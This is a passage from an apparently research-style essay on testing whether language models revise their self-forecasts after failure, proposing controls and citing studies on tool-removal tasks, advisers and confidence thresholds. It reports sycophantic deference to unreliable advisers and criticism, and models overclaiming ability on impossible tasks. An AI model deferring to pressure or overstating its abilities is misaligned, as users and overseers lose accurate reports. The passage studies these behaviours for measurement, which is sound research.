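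For the forecast test, the chosen direction should separate failed from successful attempts at the same task. Researchers should apply the push only while the model processes the failed attempt and stop before asking for the next forecast, because a push during the forecast might change it directly. They would also need to try a random direction at the same strength, and to ask for a forecast about an unrelated system. If the push lowers that forecast too, it is probably lowering the model's forecasts in general.

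If a model does learn from its failures, suppressing the signal can test whether the signal causes the learning. If it does, the model's next forecast should stay high without it. But removing one copy of a signal may do nothing, as when Kumaran and colleagues erased Gemma 3 27B's evaluation at the line break alone. Erasing both that copy and the one at the end of the answer had more effect. At one middle layer, Gemma's score for telling right answers from wrong ones (0 is chance) was 0.82 with only the end-of-answer copy erased and 0.31 with both erased.

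These Gemma experiments measured decisions and verdicts about the current question. It is still unknown whether the effect would carry over to a forecast about the next task, which is what matters here.

### More failures and less reliable feedback

A low gain could come from a firm prior or from a forecast that does not respond to evidence, and more evidence distinguishes the two. Suppose three learners start at 0.90 and then see results with a 40% success rate. The first weights its starting belief as if it were based on 10 earlier tasks, the second as if it were based on 90, and the third always forecasts 0.90.

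| Results seen | Prior worth 10 tasks | Prior worth 90 tasks | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The firm learner and the fixed one differ by 0.05 after ten results, which would be hard to detect in a small study, and by 0.15 after forty. A gain of 0.1 after ten results can therefore be rational. It would be hard to defend only if the model had no good reason for such a firm prior, or if it revised its forecasts for another system much more readily on the same evidence.

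How much the model changes its forecast should also depend on how reliable the feedback is. If a test program gives the right verdict only half the time, its reports contain no information and the forecast should not change. If it is right 90% of the time, the forecast should change nearly as much as it would with perfect feedback. The model has to be given these rates, because otherwise ignoring them would not be evidence of a belief-updating failure.

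Kumaran and Fleming's group varied the adviser's stated accuracy in this way. Someone following Bayes' theorem should switch to the adviser's answer only when their own confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched even when its confidence was above the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
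|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma took accuracy into account, but it also deferred to an adviser no more accurate than chance. Similarly, a model might lower its forecast after any report of failure and lower it somewhat more when the report is reliable. Only the extra reduction would be good evidence of updating.

### From one task to general ability

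The patient who could not put on gloves in the hospital but expected no trouble at home had learned something from the failure, but not enough. To look for this in a model, researchers could ask it, after a set of failures, to forecast how it would do on another attempt at the task, on new tasks of the same kind, and on programming tasks in general. They could also ask how it would do on a different computer, which invites the kind of excuse the patient gave.

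Ten failures at converting dates between calendars should change a model's expectations about the next such conversion a good deal, but its expectations about sorting a list only a little. The model's judgment of another system with the same failures provides a standard for how much its general belief about itself should change. If it concludes that the other system is a mediocre programmer, but that it is itself a good programmer who had trouble with dates, it is applying two standards to the same evidence. This would support a belief-updating account in which the error corrects a specific belief but not the general one.

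If the model draws the narrow conclusion in both cases, that conclusion may be right. The researcher can check by measuring how well failures at date conversion predict failures on other tasks.

### Giving a model a known deficit

Removing a tool is the experimental change most like paralysis, because the correct forecast for any task that needs the tool is zero. A high forecast is then wrong, however much weight the prior deserves.

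Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 tasks designed to be impossible. They had three models solve ordinary tasks, found the tools that every successful attempt had used, and took those tools away. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

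A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this measure. The two models that went ahead least often, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also solved the smallest share of the original tasks (51% and 50%, compared with 57% to 60% for the others), so they may have gone ahead less partly because they were more inclined to stop in general. A forecast test needs matching tasks that do not require the missing tool, for which forecasts should not change. It also needs tasks the models have not seen. Several of the models Cheng and colleagues tested gave correct answers without the necessary tool, apparently because they had seen the test data before.

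These models judged feasibility from a list of tools, before anything had gone wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where a necessary tool is present but keeps returning errors. The faulty tool is more like a paralysed arm, since the system has reason to expect it to work and can discover that it doesn't only by trying it. After several errors, the researcher would ask the model about a new task that needs the same tool. On the monitoring-failure account, the model would say that it had done the work and expect to do more. On the belief-updating account, it would report the errors accurately but still expect the tool to work next time.

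Noticing that something is absent may be a separate difficulty. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handle contradictory instructions far better than missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open models did poorly when the researchers removed tools.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can damage the model itself. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that closely resembles clinical cases. When asked whether it knew a story, a deliberately damaged Llama 2 model began, "Yes, I am familiar with the story of Cinder", before reaching its length limit. Its attempt to tell the story was a fragment of a sentence. But a model could know a story without being able to tell it, and the researchers chose this example as an illustration. A proper test would ask the model how well it could tell the next story. Compression, which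 Izawa and colleagues used, could also create a deficit, but researchers would first need to confirm which abilities it had impaired.

### Style, lost context and compliance

A model that has learned to sound confident might keep forecasting a 0.9 chance of success regardless of the evidence it has registered. Comparing its forecasts with its choices can reveal this. If it still forecasts 0.9 but starts turning down tasks or asking for help, it may have learned more than its forecasts show, or it may have become more cautious. To separate these explanations, the researcher should tell the model when to attempt a task, for example only if the chance of success is above 60%, and repeat the test with other thresholds.

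*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did this for multiple-choice questions and showed that the wording of the instructions can affect the result. Instructions that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made Gemma decline everything at a threshold of 100%. With the original wording, they might have concluded that Gemma could not act on its confidence. A forecast experiment should therefore use several wordings and select them on separate questions before looking at the main results.

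Lost context is easier to rule out. The results should stay in the conversation, and the model should list the tasks it failed after it makes the new forecast, since asking for the list earlier could remind it of the failures. A model that cannot produce the list may have lost the evidence, in which case its high forecast is not evidence about updating.

How a failed attempt is recorded also matters, because the model can copy its text. In Gumaan's experiments, replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in the model's tendency to repeat it, while telling the model not to repeat it did not help. Some runs of a forecast experiment could replace the failed programs with such descriptions.

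The most serious rival explanation is compliance, since a model may lower its forecast simply because someone has criticised it. Experimenters can test for this by giving the model false reports of failure. The reports should concern work that the model can check, such as a program whose correct output is visible, because a model that cannot check its work has good reason to believe a test program that reports a failure. If the model revises its forecast as much after false reports as after true ones, its revisions do not show that it has learned from failure.

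In Theron's data, for example, models were instructed to re-examine earlier steps when confidence was low. An inserted rating of 10% made Llama 3.1 8B go back over its work in 92.3% of cases when the step was wrong and 91.7% when the steps were right. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B went back less often, but also at similar rates whether the steps were right or wrong. This isn't a fault, since the models were following an instruction, but a researcher who had tested only the wrong steps could easily have mistaken it for error detection.

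Feedback had a similarly indiscriminate effect in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked models where they had encountered pairs of words. Corrective feedback lowered their stated confidence, and whether an answer was right did not reliably predict how confident they were. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates pressure ("are you sure?") from messages that contain new evidence, which suggests a further control, since only the evidence should change a forecast.

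Researchers also need a record of what the model believed before the criticism. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. The study counts false reversals, in which the agent gives up a correct claim, and examines what the agent does to the files it is working on.

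Compliance may be impossible to remove completely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user's false claim is ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. They found that the internal components behind such deference also support updating in general, and that models respond differently to different sources. If they are right, training a model to resist criticism might also stop it learning from its failures. It would be better to skip that training, have an impartial test program report the results, and subtract how much the model revises after false reports from how much it revises after true ones.

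### Results that would count against both accounts

A model might notice most of its failures, lower its forecast by a sensible amount, and then start the next conversation with a forecast of 0.9 again. Its monitoring and updating would both be working. The overclaiming would come from its starting belief, which it learned in training and which no single conversation can change.

It would also count against both accounts if the stated forecast stayed at 0.9 while the model's choices, under a fixed threshold, tracked its real success rate. The model would have registered the failures and used them in its choices, and only its stated forecast would be wrong. Readout failure would also count against both accounts. Fukui's contract review may be an example, though it would be more convincing if the model's private note had also changed its work.

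If a model revised its forecasts equally after true and false reports, compliance would explain the apparent updating. If its forecasts rose after accurate reports of failure, in many runs and with several wordings, neither a missing signal nor a low gain could explain the rise, because these faults can keep a forecast from falling but can't push it up.
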